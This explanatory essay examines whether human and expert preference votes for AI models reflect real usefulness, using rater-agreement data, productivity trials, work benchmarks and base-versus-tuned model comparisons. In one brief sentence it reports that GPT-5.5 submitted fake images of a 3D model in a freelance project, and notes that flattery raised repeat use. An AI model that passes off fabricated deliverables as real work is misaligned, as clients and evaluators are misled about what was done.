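| Arena visitors and graduate students, Llama battles | 72.8% and 77.8% |
| The two graduate students, Llama battles | 89.8% |
| Arena visitors and graduate students, GPT-3.5 battles | 73.8% and 83.1% |
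| The two graduate students, GPT-3.5 battles | 79.4% |

Ouyang and colleagues call their agreement rates quite high for such a complex task, and the rates are far above the 50% that guessing would produce. OpenAI's contractors also agreed with its researchers at least as often as the researchers agreed with each other, so careful contractors seem to be at least as consistent as the researchers.

Agreement sets a ceiling on accuracy. If two people disagree about which answer is better, and one answer really is better, one of them is wrong. The contractors who produced training data disagreed 27.4% of the time, so on such questions they must have been wrong at least 13.7% of the time on average. (When the choice is a matter of taste, neither is wrong.)

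High agreement between raters doesn't guarantee that they are accurate, because they can make the same mistake. Suppose each rater picks the better answer 90% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. Two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of the time. Now suppose the worse answer is more convincing for one prompt in five, and each rater picks it 90% of the time on those prompts. The raters still agree 82% of the time, but each picks the better answer only 74% of the time.

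A majority vote among many raters would nearly always cancel out independent mistakes, but it would almost always pick a wrong answer that most raters found more convincing. When Stiennon and colleagues took the most common choice of three contractors, agreement with the researchers rose from 72% to 77%, so some of the contractors' mistakes were independent. This comparison can't reveal mistakes that the contractors and researchers shared.

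The Arena figures contain some evidence of shared mistakes. Chiang and colleagues attribute most of the disagreement between the visitors and the graduate students, who checked facts with a search engine, to visitors making mistakes or overlooking factual errors. In both sets of battles, the visitors favored the stronger model less than the students did. Against GPT-3.5-Turbo, the visitors' votes gave GPT-4-Turbo 76.3% of the wins, while the students gave it 82.5% and 89.4%. These win rates correspond to Elo leads of about 203 points for the visitors and about 269 and 370 for the students. Careless voting would also shrink the stronger model's lead.

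On the GPT-3.5 battles, one student agreed with the visitors more often than with the other student, so expert judgment wasn't a fixed standard either. The students were experts only compared with the average visitor. Most of the 58 "expert-level" raters in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* were also graduate students.

### Do doctors do better?

Medicine is a better test of expertise because researchers have recently collected many judgments of AI answers from physicians. The largest collection comes from HealthBench, a medical benchmark in which physicians mark whether a model's answer meets a written criterion. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 of these judgments by 186 physicians. Most cases had two graders, and the physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases.

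Much of that agreement could arise by chance, because the physicians marked 77% of criteria as met. Two people who each said yes 77% of the time at random would agree on about 65% of cases, so the physicians got only about a third of the way from chance to perfect agreement. Two physicians did better in *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese version of the benchmark. They graded 911 items and got about halfway from chance to perfect agreement (a kappa of 0.51). Yes and no were about equally common there, so they agreed roughly 76% of the time, a rate similar to that of OpenAI's contractors.

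Agreement also depends on the task. In *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026), physicians agreed with each other on 67% of scores for one set of diagnostic cases and on 95% for a set of cases about managing patients. LLM judges could not reliably replace them. The best one matched the physicians' level of agreement on only three of the five tasks. On the diagnostic cases where physicians agreed least, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with them only 28% to 30% of the time, while Gemini 3.1 Pro did so 68% of the time.

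Differences in how strictly physicians graded explained only 2.4% of the variation in HealthBench grades, and the criterion explained 15.8%. Most of the rest depended on the particular case. Physicians tended to agree about clearly good and clearly bad answers and to disagree about those in between. Borgohain and Mariathas measured an answer's quality by the same physicians' grades, which partly accounts for this pattern, but a weaker version remained when they left out the grades for the case in question. Experts may therefore be able to confirm that a model that answers the question is better than one that doesn't, but be unable to determine which of two competent assistants is better.

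The length of an answer did not predict whether physicians would disagree about it. This is only weak evidence that length didn't influence their judgments, because if long answers impressed all the physicians equally, length would not cause disagreement.

Physicians had more than twice the odds of disagreeing when a prompt was ambiguous or left out relevant context, but no higher odds than usual when the medical question itself had no settled answer. So physicians who grade answers to other people's questions have some of the same trouble as OpenAI's contractors in working out what the asker meant. Arena visitors know what they meant but often can't check the answer.

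*MedArena* (2026) comes closer to combining the two advantages. Clinicians type in their own medical questions, compare answers from two randomly chosen models and explain their choice. Only about a third of the questions resembled the factual recall that medical exams test. The rest involved tasks such as choosing a treatment, writing clinical notes or communicating with patients. In their explanations, clinicians mentioned depth, detail and clear presentation more often than accuracy.

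Perhaps both answers were usually accurate, so accuracy seldom decided the vote. Clinicians also have good reason to want a clear and detailed answer about a treatment. But clinicians who took detail as a sign of accuracy and didn't look further would give the same explanations, and their votes wouldn't distinguish them from clinicians who had checked.

The ranking of the models stayed stable when the researchers controlled for length and formatting, which suggests that the ranking did not depend on either. But with 1,571 votes spread over 12 models, each score would have a margin of error of around 40 Elo points. On Chatbot Arena, a standard deviation of extra length raised a model's score by about that much, so an effect of that size could easily go unnoticed. The controls also don't address the problem in Gudibande and colleagues' actor-critic example, where the right and wrong answers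 were similar in length and layout.

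## Do people get more done with the models they prefer?

Raters who misjudge individual answers might still choose the model that helps them most. To find out whether they do, researchers have to measure both what people achieve with each model and which one they prefer.

### What a direct test needs

In an ideal test, each person does similar tasks with both models, without knowing which is which. The tasks have outcomes that someone else can check, such as whether a program passes its tests. Participants say which model they prefer before they see their results, so their scores can't influence their preference. The researchers also randomise the order of the models, because people improve with practice, which would otherwise favour the second model.

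If everyone uses both models, researchers can test whether each person does better with the one they prefer, as well as whether the more popular model gets better results on average. A model that 60% of people prefer might be the best choice for them but a poor one for everyone else.

*Scalable AI-based clinical communication training and automated assessment* (2026) comes close to this design. 59 people practised clinical conversations with an animated avatar, once using GPT-4o-mini and once using HAL, a model trained to sound human. When asked which they would rather use in future, 27 chose GPT-4o-mini, 18 chose HAL and 14 would use either. Counting those 14 as ties gives GPT-4o-mini a win rate of 58%, or a lead of 53 Elo points. But the participants' communication scores were practically identical, at 0.437 with GPT-4o-mini and 0.438 with HAL.

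With so few people, neither result is precise. The margin of error on the difference in scores was about 8% of the average score, so one model may have been slightly better for practice. Even if opinion were evenly divided, a split at least as uneven as 27 to 18 would occur by chance nearly a quarter of the time.

A preference may also not carry over to a new setting. In *HAL* (2026), people chatted with the same two models side by side, as in a chatbot arena, and judged HAL more human-like than GPT-4o-mini. When the models spoke through an avatar, 54% of participants found GPT-4o-mini more natural and 22% chose HAL.

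### Programmers and their assistants

In *The RealHumanEval*, Mozannar, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested whether programmers work faster with the assistants they favor. They gave 243 people, mostly computer science students, 35 minutes to solve as many short coding tasks as they could, and checked the solutions with hidden tests. One group had no AI, and the others had either autocomplete, which suggests code as the programmer types, or a chat window. The researchers assigned participants to groups at random, except for a GPT-4o group they added later.

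Each person used only one assistant, so nobody voted between two. The researchers instead recorded how often people accepted suggestions or copied code from the chat, and asked them to rate the assistant's helpfulness at the end. CodeLlama-34b and CodeLlama-7b are larger and smaller coding models from Meta:

| | GPT-3.5 | CodeLlama-34b | CodeLlama-7b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in time per task (400 seconds without AI) | −78 s | −64 s | +10 s |
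| Autocomplete suggestions accepted | 15% | 5% | 9% |
| Chat replies from which people copied code | 35% | 27% | 29% |
| Helpfulness rating, out of 10 | 5.1 | 3.3 | 4.2 |

CodeLlama-34b saved nearly as much time as GPT-3.5, yet people used its suggestions least and rated it below the smaller CodeLlama, which saved no time. Its faults were easy to notice. More than half of the comments on its autocomplete complained about missing context, and some suggestions were in the wrong programming language. Its chat replies took about ten seconds, twice as long as the others', but the wait did not significantly affect how people performed.

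The mismatch involves only one of the three models, and most groups had 25 to 35 people. The difference in acceptance between the two CodeLlamas could be due to chance (p = 0.19), and so could the time CodeLlama-34b saved compared with no AI (p = 0.12). GPT-3.5 came first for both preference and speed. No assistant significantly increased the number of tasks people completed, possibly because the sessions were so short.

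The study also gives some evidence of how fine-tuning affects people's opinions. Participants rated chat assistants as significantly more helpful than autocomplete, but within each family of models they performed about equally well with either. The chat assistants were tuned for conversation, while the CodeLlama autocomplete models were base models. But people may have liked the chat window itself, so the higher ratings can't all be attributed to tuning.

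Programmers often accept a suggestion just to look at it properly and then delete it. Mozannar and colleagues therefore checked whether accepted code was still there 15, 30 and 60 seconds later. Code from GPT-3.5 and CodeLlama-34b survived more often than code from CodeLlama-7b, which matches the time savings. Retention was a better guide to what helped programmers than acceptance.

### A small tuned model against a large base model

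*Evaluating Human-Language Model Interaction* (Lee, Srivastava and colleagues, 2022) measured both what crowd workers achieved with each of several models and what they thought of it. The models, now obsolete, included a small tuned version of GPT-3 and a much larger base version, the same pairing as in OpenAI's best-known InstructGPT result.

In one task, 342 people answered multiple-choice questions and could ask a model for advice on half of them. In another, 350 people spent half an hour on a crossword with a model's help. In a third, 39 people corrected the models' summaries of news articles, while a separate group of raters judged the uncorrected summaries.

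| | Large tuned | Small tuned | Large base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiz: helpfulness, out of 5 | 4.60 | 3.84 | 3.52 |
| Quiz: users' correct answers | 69% | 52% | 48% |
| Crossword: helpfulness, out of 5 | 3.14 | 2.27 | 1.92 |
| Crossword: users' correct letters | 63% | 47% | 55% |
| Summaries: judged faithful to the article by outside raters | 65% | 89% | 57% |
| Summaries: words users changed | 12.4 | 16.3 | 14.2 |

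In both the quiz and the crossword, people rated the large tuned model most helpful and did best with it. Ratings were less reliable for choosing between the small tuned model and the large base model. People rated the small tuned model more helpful in both tasks, but they did about as well with either model in the quiz and got fewer letters right with the small one in the crossword.

For the crossword, the differences between these two models are within sampling error on both measures. The result is therefore weak evidence that the large base model helped more, and it doesn't suggest that the small model's higher rating reflected better help. Lee and colleagues suspect that people mistook confident, fluent misinformation for help. For example, when asked who won the 2018 World Cup, the small model answered "The United States".

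On one of the five crossword puzzles, people did significantly worse with the large tuned model than with other models, though they were more likely to call it helpful. Crossword solvers can catch some wrong answers because the letters have to fit the crossing words, but most requests to a chatbot have no such check.

People who only read an answer can judge it differently from people who have to work with it, as happened with the summaries. Outside raters thought the small tuned model's summaries were the most faithful and relevant, but the people correcting them changed more words than with any other model. The small model had copied much longer stretches of the articles, which kept its summaries accurate but apparently didn't make them good starting points.

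Users also adapted to the models. Some people using the large base model discovered that it did better if they typed the beginning of a sentence, such as "cancer is caused by", instead of a question. A vote on one reply to an ordinary question can't measure what a model can do once its user has learned how to prompt it.

### Good advice that people could not use

Patients face a similar problem when they have to decide what to tell a chatbot and how far to trust it. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of everyday medical situations. Participants had to decide what care they needed, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and name the conditions they had considered. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they normally would, which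 was mostly a web search.

Given the full descriptions, the models identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average, but people using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%. The control group had 1.76 times higher odds of identifying one than the models' users did, and chose the right level of care at least as often.

In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out something important. The models mentioned a relevant condition in about two thirds to three quarters of conversations, but users often left it out of their final answers.

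Bean and colleagues' study shows how much a judgment of the answer alone can leave out, though it doesn't test whether people did better with the model they preferred. A doctor who read GPT-4o's reply to a complete description would usually have good reason to approve of it, but the same model was much less help to people who gave it incomplete descriptions. Replacing the patients with a language model didn't reproduce the problem. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, and their results on each scenario were unrelated to those of real people.

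The study used 2024 models, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing details. That skill would be hard to see in a comparison of single replies, because raters might well prefer a model that answers immediately over one that asks a question first.

### Developers who felt faster

People can also be wrong about whether AI is helping them at all. In early 2025, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced programmers (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). The programmers listed 246 real tasks from software projects they had worked on for five years on average, and a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI for each task. When they could, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and Anthropic's Claude models.

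Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39%. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still thought it had cut it by 20%.

The developers were quite good at predicting which tasks would take longest, so they weren't simply bad at judging time. With AI, they spent less time writing code and more time writing prompts, waiting and checking the results. They accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions. Some said the work felt easier, which might explain why it seemed quicker.

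The trial compared AI with no AI, so it doesn't show that people choose badly between two models. Someone who overestimates every assistant by the same amount will still rank them correctly. But the trial does show that even experts can be wrong about how long a job took them after they have finished it and know that their code works. They never see how long the same task would have taken without AI.

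Other trials found large time savings. In *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023), programmers were asked to build a simple web server as quickly as possible, and those with GitHub's Copilot assistant finished 56% faster. The task was small and self-contained, whereas METR's developers worked on projects of over a million lines that they already knew well. The two results can both be right, since an assistant helps less when a developer already knows the code.

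The slowdown METR found is also out of date. In a second trial that began in August 2025, METR (2026) found that tasks took developers from the first trial 18% less time with AI, and new recruits 4% less, though both confidence intervals include no effect. METR thinks the true savings are probably larger, because many developers now refuse to take part if they might have to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants held back some tasks for the same reason. Epoch AI has since used three AI models to estimate how long work by contributors to OpenAI's Codex software would take an experienced developer without AI. On a small but growing share of days, a contributor's work would take more than 24 hours by this estimate.

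Developers' estimates of their own gains are still hard to interpret. In a survey published in May, METR (2026) found that people thought AI made them three times as fast at the median, but multiplied the value of their work by only 1.4 to 2. They estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025, when METR's first trial was finding a slowdown. They may have been right, since they were not the trial's participants and did different work. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they had the earlier trial in mind.

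### Winning a comparison and finishing the job

Two well-known benchmarks have people compare an AI's output with a professional's on larger pieces of work. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) uses tasks from 44 occupations, such as preparing a spreadsheet or a slide deck, that took experts about seven hours on average. Other experts in the same field judged the results without being told who or what had produced them. They spent over an hour on each comparison, far longer than an arena visitor would. Claude Opus 4.1 did best, winning or tying against the professionals' work 47.6% of the time.

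That same month, *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) reported how well AIs did on 240 projects, mostly from the freelance site Upwork, with a median length of 11.5 hours. An AI succeeded on a project if evaluators thought its work met the brief at least as well as the freelancer's and that a reasonable client would accept it. The best AI succeeded on 2.5% of the projects.

The same model could score very differently on the two benchmarks because they contain different work. GDPval leaves out tasks that need proprietary software or contact with other people, and it supplies all the necessary context. Much of its work consists of documents, spreadsheets and presentations. The freelance projects include architecture, animation, audio and product design, and one missing or broken part can make the whole delivery useless. If a project has ten essential parts and an AI has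 an independent 90% chance of getting each one right, it has about a 35% chance of getting all ten right.

What evaluators are asked also matters. A GDPval expert can prefer an AI's report to a colleague's even if both need more work, whereas Mazeika and colleagues' evaluators decide whether the client could use the work. Those evaluators agreed with one another more than 94% of the time, compared with 71% for GDPval's experts, but this doesn't show that they are more reliable. When 97.5% of projects fail, chance alone would produce 95% agreement.

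Presentation also affected GDPval's results. Claude did particularly well on layout and GPT-5 on accuracy. Telling GPT-5 to check its files, including how they looked, raised its win rate by five percentage points and removed the black squares that had appeared in more than half of its PDFs. Extra formatting may be only decorative in a chat, but a client could reasonably reject a report because of defects like these.

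A win-or-tie rate like GDPval's can be converted into time saved. Suppose someone first tries the AI, checks its work, and does the whole task by hand if the result isn't good enough. Then

time saved = (success rate × time by hand) − checking time

If a task takes seven hours by hand, checking takes an hour and the success rate is 47.6%, a person saves an average of 2.3 hours. On a two-hour task with the same checking time and success rate, they lose a few minutes on average. The formula also holds only if the person can tell which results are good enough. Work that they wrongly accept may take more time to fix later than it saved.

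*Joules-to-GDP* (2026) goes further and credits an AI with a task's dollar value and time savings every time a language model judges that it won or tied. Relying on an AI judge could overstate the benefit considerably. When the Center for AI Safety, which co-developed the Remote Labor Index, tried AI judges on its own freelance projects, they ranked the models roughly correctly but overestimated GPT-5.5's success rate almost threefold, 凤凰网 reported in July 2026. In one project, GPT-5.5 had submitted fake images of a 3D model, which a judge could detect only by opening the 3D model itself.

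Scores on the freelance projects have since risen fast. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reached 16.1% by July 2026, helped by a second agent that inspected the work as a demanding client would and sent it back for changes. In November, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page reported a score of 41.3% for the new model. The 2.5% score from a year earlier is therefore out of date, though AI still fails most of the projects.

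Anthropic's table also includes two models that scored about equally in head-to-head comparisons but differed in how much work they finished. On AA-Briefcase, a test of office work, Fable 5.2 had 1,785 Elo points and a rival had 1,800. But Fable 5.2 met more of the test's written criteria (66.1% against 61.2%) and completed nearly twice as many of the freelance projects (41.3% against 21.3%). The projects are a different kind of work, so they don't prove the Elo scores wrong, but those scores would have been almost no help to someone choosing a model for such projects.

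A high rank also doesn't guarantee that a model is good enough for a particular job. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from the work of Epoch AI, a research group. None met Epoch AI's standard for an employee, not even the two that lead its index of AI capabilities.

### When approval is the result

For some tasks, how good a result is depends mostly on whether people like it. A birthday poem, for example, succeeds if its reader loves it. For such tasks, a preference vote comes close to measuring usefulness, provided the voter shares the intended reader's tastes.

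Lee and colleagues had 32 people write metaphorical sentences with help from language models. The writers were most satisfied with the sentences they wrote with the large tuned model, but outside readers gave the highest marks to those written with the large base model, 88% against 78% for the tuned one. People using the base model also worked fastest and were the most willing to use it again. None of the differences in ratings was statistically significant, but on this evidence, tuning gave the large model no clear advantage in a task where the aim is to write something people like.

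Ease and enjoyment can be benefits even when they don't speed anyone up. A programmer who finishes a little later but less tired may reasonably consider that a good trade. One developer told METR that working without AI again felt like walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber.

### Repeat use and payment

People who come back to a model have usually had time to find out whether its earlier answers worked, so repeat use should be a better signal of usefulness than a vote cast on first reading. After METR's first trial, 69% of the developers kept using Cursor. Becker and colleagues think they must have been getting something valuable from it, and that a mistaken belief that it made them faster is unlikely to be the only reason they continued.

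Still, AI had slowed these people down on average. Repeat use can show that an assistant is pleasant or reliable without showing that it saves time. Flattery can also increase repeat use, since it made people in Cheng and colleagues' experiments more willing to use a chatbot again. People may also return out of habit, or because the assistant comes with software they already have.

People have more reason to choose carefully when money is at stake. Developers who declined METR's second trial gave up $50 an hour to avoid doing half of their tasks without AI, which suggests that they valued AI highly. But METR had paid $150 an hour in the first trial, so some may have declined because of the lower rate. Subscriptions are harder to interpret, since they cover many kinds of use and employers often pay for them. Still, a customer who switches to a cheaper model they like slightly less has taken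 price into account, which arena voters don't do.

Payment for finished work is more informative, because the client can inspect the work first and loses money by accepting something unusable. But clients can still pay for mistakes they haven't noticed. And a developer who keeps paying for an assistant doesn't know how long the work would have taken without it, unless they sometimes work without it and track their time.

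## How much of a small tuned model's lead survives correction?

Researchers have measured most of these distortions on other models and tasks, so there is no single figure to subtract from the win rates that started the argument for small tuned models. OpenAI did measure the effect of length on its Reddit summaries and of a good prompt on GPT-3, and it published benchmark scores for the small InstructGPT. Everything else has to come from estimates and later models.

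### Reddit summaries of equal length

According to OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, the company's contractors tended to prefer longer summaries, and the models trained on their choices wrote summaries as long as the 48-token limit allowed. That limit was at most about twice the length of the posters' own summaries.

To correct for this, Stiennon and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to the contractors' choices, using only who wrote each summary and the ratio of the two lengths:

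log-odds that A beats B = a − b + k × ln(length of A / length of B)

As in the Bradley–Terry model, a and b are the writers' strengths. k is the effect of length, and its term drops out when the summaries are equally long. Because the formula uses the ratio of the summaries' lengths, going from 12 tokens to 24 has the same effect as going from 24 to 48.

The correction lowered the human-feedback models' win rates against the posters by about five percentage points. The 6.7B model's win rate dropped from about 70% to about 65%, a loss of roughly 40 Elo points.

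In this study's best-known result, the 1.3B human-feedback model beat a supervised model about ten times its size. Stiennon and colleagues show the corrected scores for these two models only in a chart, but the figures in their text suggest that the small model would lose about five points. The large model might gain some if its summaries were shorter than the posters'.

| Assumption | 1.3B human-feedback model | 12B supervised model | Small model's lead in Elo points | Implied win rate |
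|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 61% | 43% | 127 | 67% |
| Small model loses 5 points | 56% | 43% | 91 | 63% |
| Small model loses 5, large model gains 5 | 56% | 48% | 56 | 58% |

The last two rows are estimates. In both, the small model stays ahead and keeps between 44% and 72% of its lead in log-odds. Reversing the result would take a much larger length effect than the one OpenAI found.

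Even these estimates may overcorrect for length, because the human-feedback models' biggest advantage was in coverage, and a summary that covers more of the post is usually longer. When Stiennon and colleagues compared summaries of similar length, the 6.7B human-feedback model did better than the supervised model of the same size at every length.

The method also works outside OpenAI. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024) describes a reproduction with the open Pythia models. The benefits of RLHF grew with model size, and the 2.8B and 6.9B models both beat OpenAI's 1.3B model.

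### A prompt worth half the lead

Adding worked examples to GPT-3's prompt lowered the 175B InstructGPT's win rate against GPT-3 from 85% to 71%. This removed about 48% of InstructGPT's lead in log-odds, though the figure could be between 28% and 64% at the extremes of both margins of error.

OpenAI got this improvement without training anything, and a longer search might have found a better prompt. However, the model has to process the prompt's examples with each request, which takes extra compute.

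Ouyang and colleagues include no length-corrected win rate in their main results. To see how much a correction might matter, suppose that length accounts for a third of InstructGPT's lead, as it did for the gap between the human-feedback and supervised summarisers at 6.7B:

| Comparison for the 175B InstructGPT | Win rate | Log-odds | Elo points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Against plain GPT-3 (measured) | 85% | 1.73 | 301 |
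| Against GPT-3 with worked examples (measured) | 71% | 0.90 | 156 |
| The same, less a third for length (illustration) | 64.5% | 0.60 | 104 |

Given the margin of error on the 71%, the final win rate could be between 62% and 68%. Measured in log-odds, about a third of the original lead remains.

This is only an illustration, because the third comes from a different task. OpenAI's summarisers wrote at most 48 tokens, while its customers asked for anything from a list of ideas to a story. Both summarisers had also been fine-tuned, whereas GPT-3 had not.

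Length may not have helped InstructGPT. Ouyang and colleagues list long, hedging answers to simple questions among its faults, and told contractors that a helpful answer should not ramble. A base model can also go on too long, because no one has trained it to stop once it has answered.

The two corrections may also overlap. If the worked examples made GPT-3's answers longer, the 71% already excludes some of the effect of length, and taking off another third would subtract that part twice.

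Taking a third off the small InstructGPT's lead also assumes that the model stays ahead, because a proportional cut can never turn a lead into a deficit. A fixed deduction could reverse the result. Length added about 40 Elo points to the 6.7B summariser's result. If it added as much here, the 1.3B InstructGPT would fall behind the prompted 175B GPT-3 unless it had won more than 56% of their comparisons before the correction. Ouyang and colleagues report that the small model was ahead but don't state this win rate in their text.

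### What plain base models get wrong

Correcting for length does little to help a base model that has no examples to follow. In *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* (2024), Hewitt, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned Meta's Llama-2-7B on 1,030 example answers and compared it with the base model on AlpacaEval, where an LLM judge chose between their answers. Even with the length correction, the base model won only 2.4% of the time, a gap of about 640 Elo points.

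Hewitt and colleagues then wrote three rules that changed the base model's word probabilities without changing the model itself. The rules made the answer more likely to end as it got longer, discouraged repetition, and raised or lowered the probabilities of 15 words and symbols, such as "I" and "should". With these rules, the base model won 24.4% of the time, which put it about 196 points behind. The rules contain no facts and nothing about how to carry out a request, yet they removed about 70% of the tuned model's lead in log-odds.

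Other incomplete kinds of training also helped. Training the model on the answers alone, without the requests, raised its win rate to 43.3%. Training it only to write poems raised the win rate to 23.7%, and the model still wrote a recipe when asked for one.

This suggests that the base model could already match answers to requests. To check, Hewitt and colleagues measured how often models assigned a higher probability to the right answer to a request than to a good answer to a different request. The base model did so 80.4% of the time and the tuned model 77.4%.

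So a huge win rate over a plain base model can come from fixing a few simple faults. This helps the user, who gets an answer that stops when it should, but the size of the win rate is a poor measure of how much tuning added to the model's knowledge or reasoning.

### Small tuned models against large prompted ones

The fairest test of the claim for small models would give the large base model the best available prompt. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) compared base and tuned models of several sizes in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*. They wrote a prompt with three example answers and general instructions to be helpful, honest and polite. Each example had a friendly opening and a closing summary, and most had a numbered list in between. GPT-4 then scored the models' answers to 800 requests on several qualities, each from 1 to 5.

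| Model | Helpfulness | Factuality | Average words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, tuned with RLHF | 4.10 | 4.26 | 247 |
| Vicuna 7B, tuned with SFT | 4.43 | 4.33 | 185 |
| Llama 2 70B, base, no examples | 3.70 | 3.78 | 167 |
| Llama 2 70B, base, one example | 4.60 | 4.54 | 155 |
| Llama 2 70B, base, three examples | 4.72 | 4.65 | 171 |
| Llama 2 70B, tuned with RLHF | 4.50 | 4.54 | 258 |

Without examples in its prompt, the 70B base model lost to both tuned 7B models, as GPT-3 had lost to the small InstructGPT. With one example, it beat both, and its answers were shorter than theirs. With three, it also beat its own tuned version. On this evidence, the small models' lead depended on giving the large model a poor prompt.

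These scores come from GPT-4, which may respond to style. When Lin and colleagues gave the 7B base model plainly written examples, its helpfulness score rose only from 3.05 to 3.32. With the restyled examples and the general instructions, the score reached 4.22. Its factuality score also rose, from 3.56 to 4.16, though the model's knowledge had not changed. The restyled prompt may have drawn out more careful answers, or GPT-4 may have given well-presented answers too much credit for accuracy.

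Lin and colleagues also examined which words tuning changes by comparing each token in the tuned models' answers with what the base model would have written next. For Llama 2 7B, the tuned model's token was the base model's top prediction 77.7% of the time and among its top three 92.2% of the time. Most of the larger changes involved words like "However", "Thank" and "Remember", and phrases that refuse a request or warn of danger. This fits the view that tuning mainly draws on knowledge already in the base model, but counting tokens can understate the effect, since a single "not" can reverse an answer.

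A reply the following year gave tuned models much more credit. Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, tried the same prompt on more base models. They used MT-Bench, a set of two-part conversations that GPT-4 scores from 1 to 10. Their results include several comparisons between small tuned models and large prompted ones:

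| Model | First answer | Second answer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, tuned | 7.14 | 5.91 |
| Llama 2 70B, base with prompt | 7.61 | 6.61 |
| Llama 3 8B, tuned | 8.29 | 7.42 |
| Llama 3 70B, base with prompt | 7.71 | 5.09 |
| GPT-4, base with prompt | 7.96 | 5.04 |
| GPT-4, tuned | 8.96 | 9.03 |

Among the Llama 2 models, the large base model again beat the small tuned one. Among the Llama 3 models, the small tuned model beat a base model almost nine times its size on both answers, and it also beat the base version of GPT-4. So a small tuned model can keep its lead over a well-prompted base model. Developers may have become better at tuning between the two generations. MT-Bench also includes maths and coding, where Lin and colleagues accept that a model may still need tuning.

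The gap on second answers is partly due to the prompt, whose three examples each showed a single exchange. When Zhao and colleagues wrote examples with two exchanges, Llama 3.1 8B's average over both answers rose from 6.13 to as much as 6.97, closing almost half of the gap to the tuned version's 8.00. They narrowed the gap on first answers further by searching for better examples, but they chose those examples by their effect on MT-Bench scores, so the improvement may not carry over to other requests.

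Zhao and colleagues also paired questions in the prompt with the wrong answers. Answers taken from other questions on the same subject did much less harm than answers from a different subject, whose style didn't fit. Showing only the answers worked almost as well as the full prompt. Much of the examples' benefit therefore comes from showing what an answer should look like, which is also the easiest thing for a rater to notice.

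### Was the small InstructGPT right as often?

Ouyang and colleagues tested all their models on academic benchmarks with answer keys. These scores compare the 1.3B InstructGPT directly with the 175B GPT-3, with a few worked examples in the prompt for both:

| Benchmark | 1.3B GPT-3 | 1.3B InstructGPT | 175B GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (questions that need arithmetic on a passage) | 25.4 | 23.9 | 35.3 |
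| SQuADv2 (questions about a passage) | 58.9 | 58.3 | 69.8 |
| QuAC (a series of questions about a passage) | 36.0 | 39.4 | 45.4 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation) | 55.0% | 55.9% | 79.1% |
| French to English translation | 31.4 | 27.7 | 39.9 |

The DROP, SQuADv2 and QuAC scores measure how closely an answer's words match the reference, and the translation score measures overlap with a human translation. The large base model is well ahead in every row. It also won on the three other language-understanding benchmarks that Ouyang and colleagues used, and on all eight when the prompts had no examples.

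Tuning did little to close the benchmark gap between the small InstructGPT and the 175B model. On five of the eight benchmarks, the small InstructGPT scored lower than the untuned model of its own size. It closed the largest share of the gap on QuAC, about a third.

The small InstructGPT gave slightly fewer true answers than its own base model (29.7% against 31.2%) on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. But its answers were more often both true and informative (28.5% against 19.3%). The 175B GPT-3 scored 25.1% on that combined measure, so the small tuned model beat the large base model on a test of correctness.

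Ouyang and colleagues point out that InstructGPT's customers rarely asked for anything like DROP. Scoring answers against a reference can also penalise a model for wording them differently, but that doesn't explain the result on HellaSwag, where a model only has to choose an ending. As with the models that imitated ChatGPT, people's preference for the model rose much more than its ability on tasks with a known answer.

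Fine-tuning can even remove knowledge that a prompt would bring out. Lin and colleagues asked two versions of Mistral 7B whether Facebook's parent company had changed its name. The base model with their prompt answered that the company was now called Meta, but the tuned version said the name had not changed. This is only one question, but it shows how a model can become better at answering requests while getting some answers wrong.

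### Turning votes into a multiple of compute

OpenAI's claim that training on human feedback helped more than a hundredfold increase in size rests on converting votes into an amount of scaling. Davidson and colleagues give this kind of conversion a general definition, the compute-equivalent gain. To calculate it:

1. Measure how well a model trained with an amount of compute C performs.
2. Apply the improvement, such as fine-tuning, and measure its performance again.
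3. Estimate C′, the compute needed to train a model that performs as well without the improvement.

The compute-equivalent gain is C′ / C. Davidson and colleagues relied on other researchers' published results, which usually gave them only a lower limit.

Based on the contractors' preferences, the paper estimates a gain of more than 3,900 for InstructGPT, multiplying more than 30 for SFT by more than 130 for RLHF. Its footnote instead multiplies 4 by 130 to get 520, without explaining the difference. The paper calls the result "overly optimistic" because RLHF trains the model to win exactly this kind of vote. On many benchmarks, it found no gain.

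By the same method, the worked examples in GPT-3's prompt helped more than a 130-fold increase in compute would. Davidson and colleagues estimate much smaller gains from similar prompts on benchmarks, equivalent to increasing compute more than 26-fold on SuperGLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks, and about twofold on two others. Either the examples helped far more with customers' requests than with benchmarks, or votes give higher estimates than other measures would for the same improvement.

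When extra size wins a model few votes, the multiple becomes large, and any bias in the votes grows with it. If ten times more compute raises a model's log-odds of winning by b, and an improvement raises them by g, then

compute-equivalent gain = 10^(g / b)

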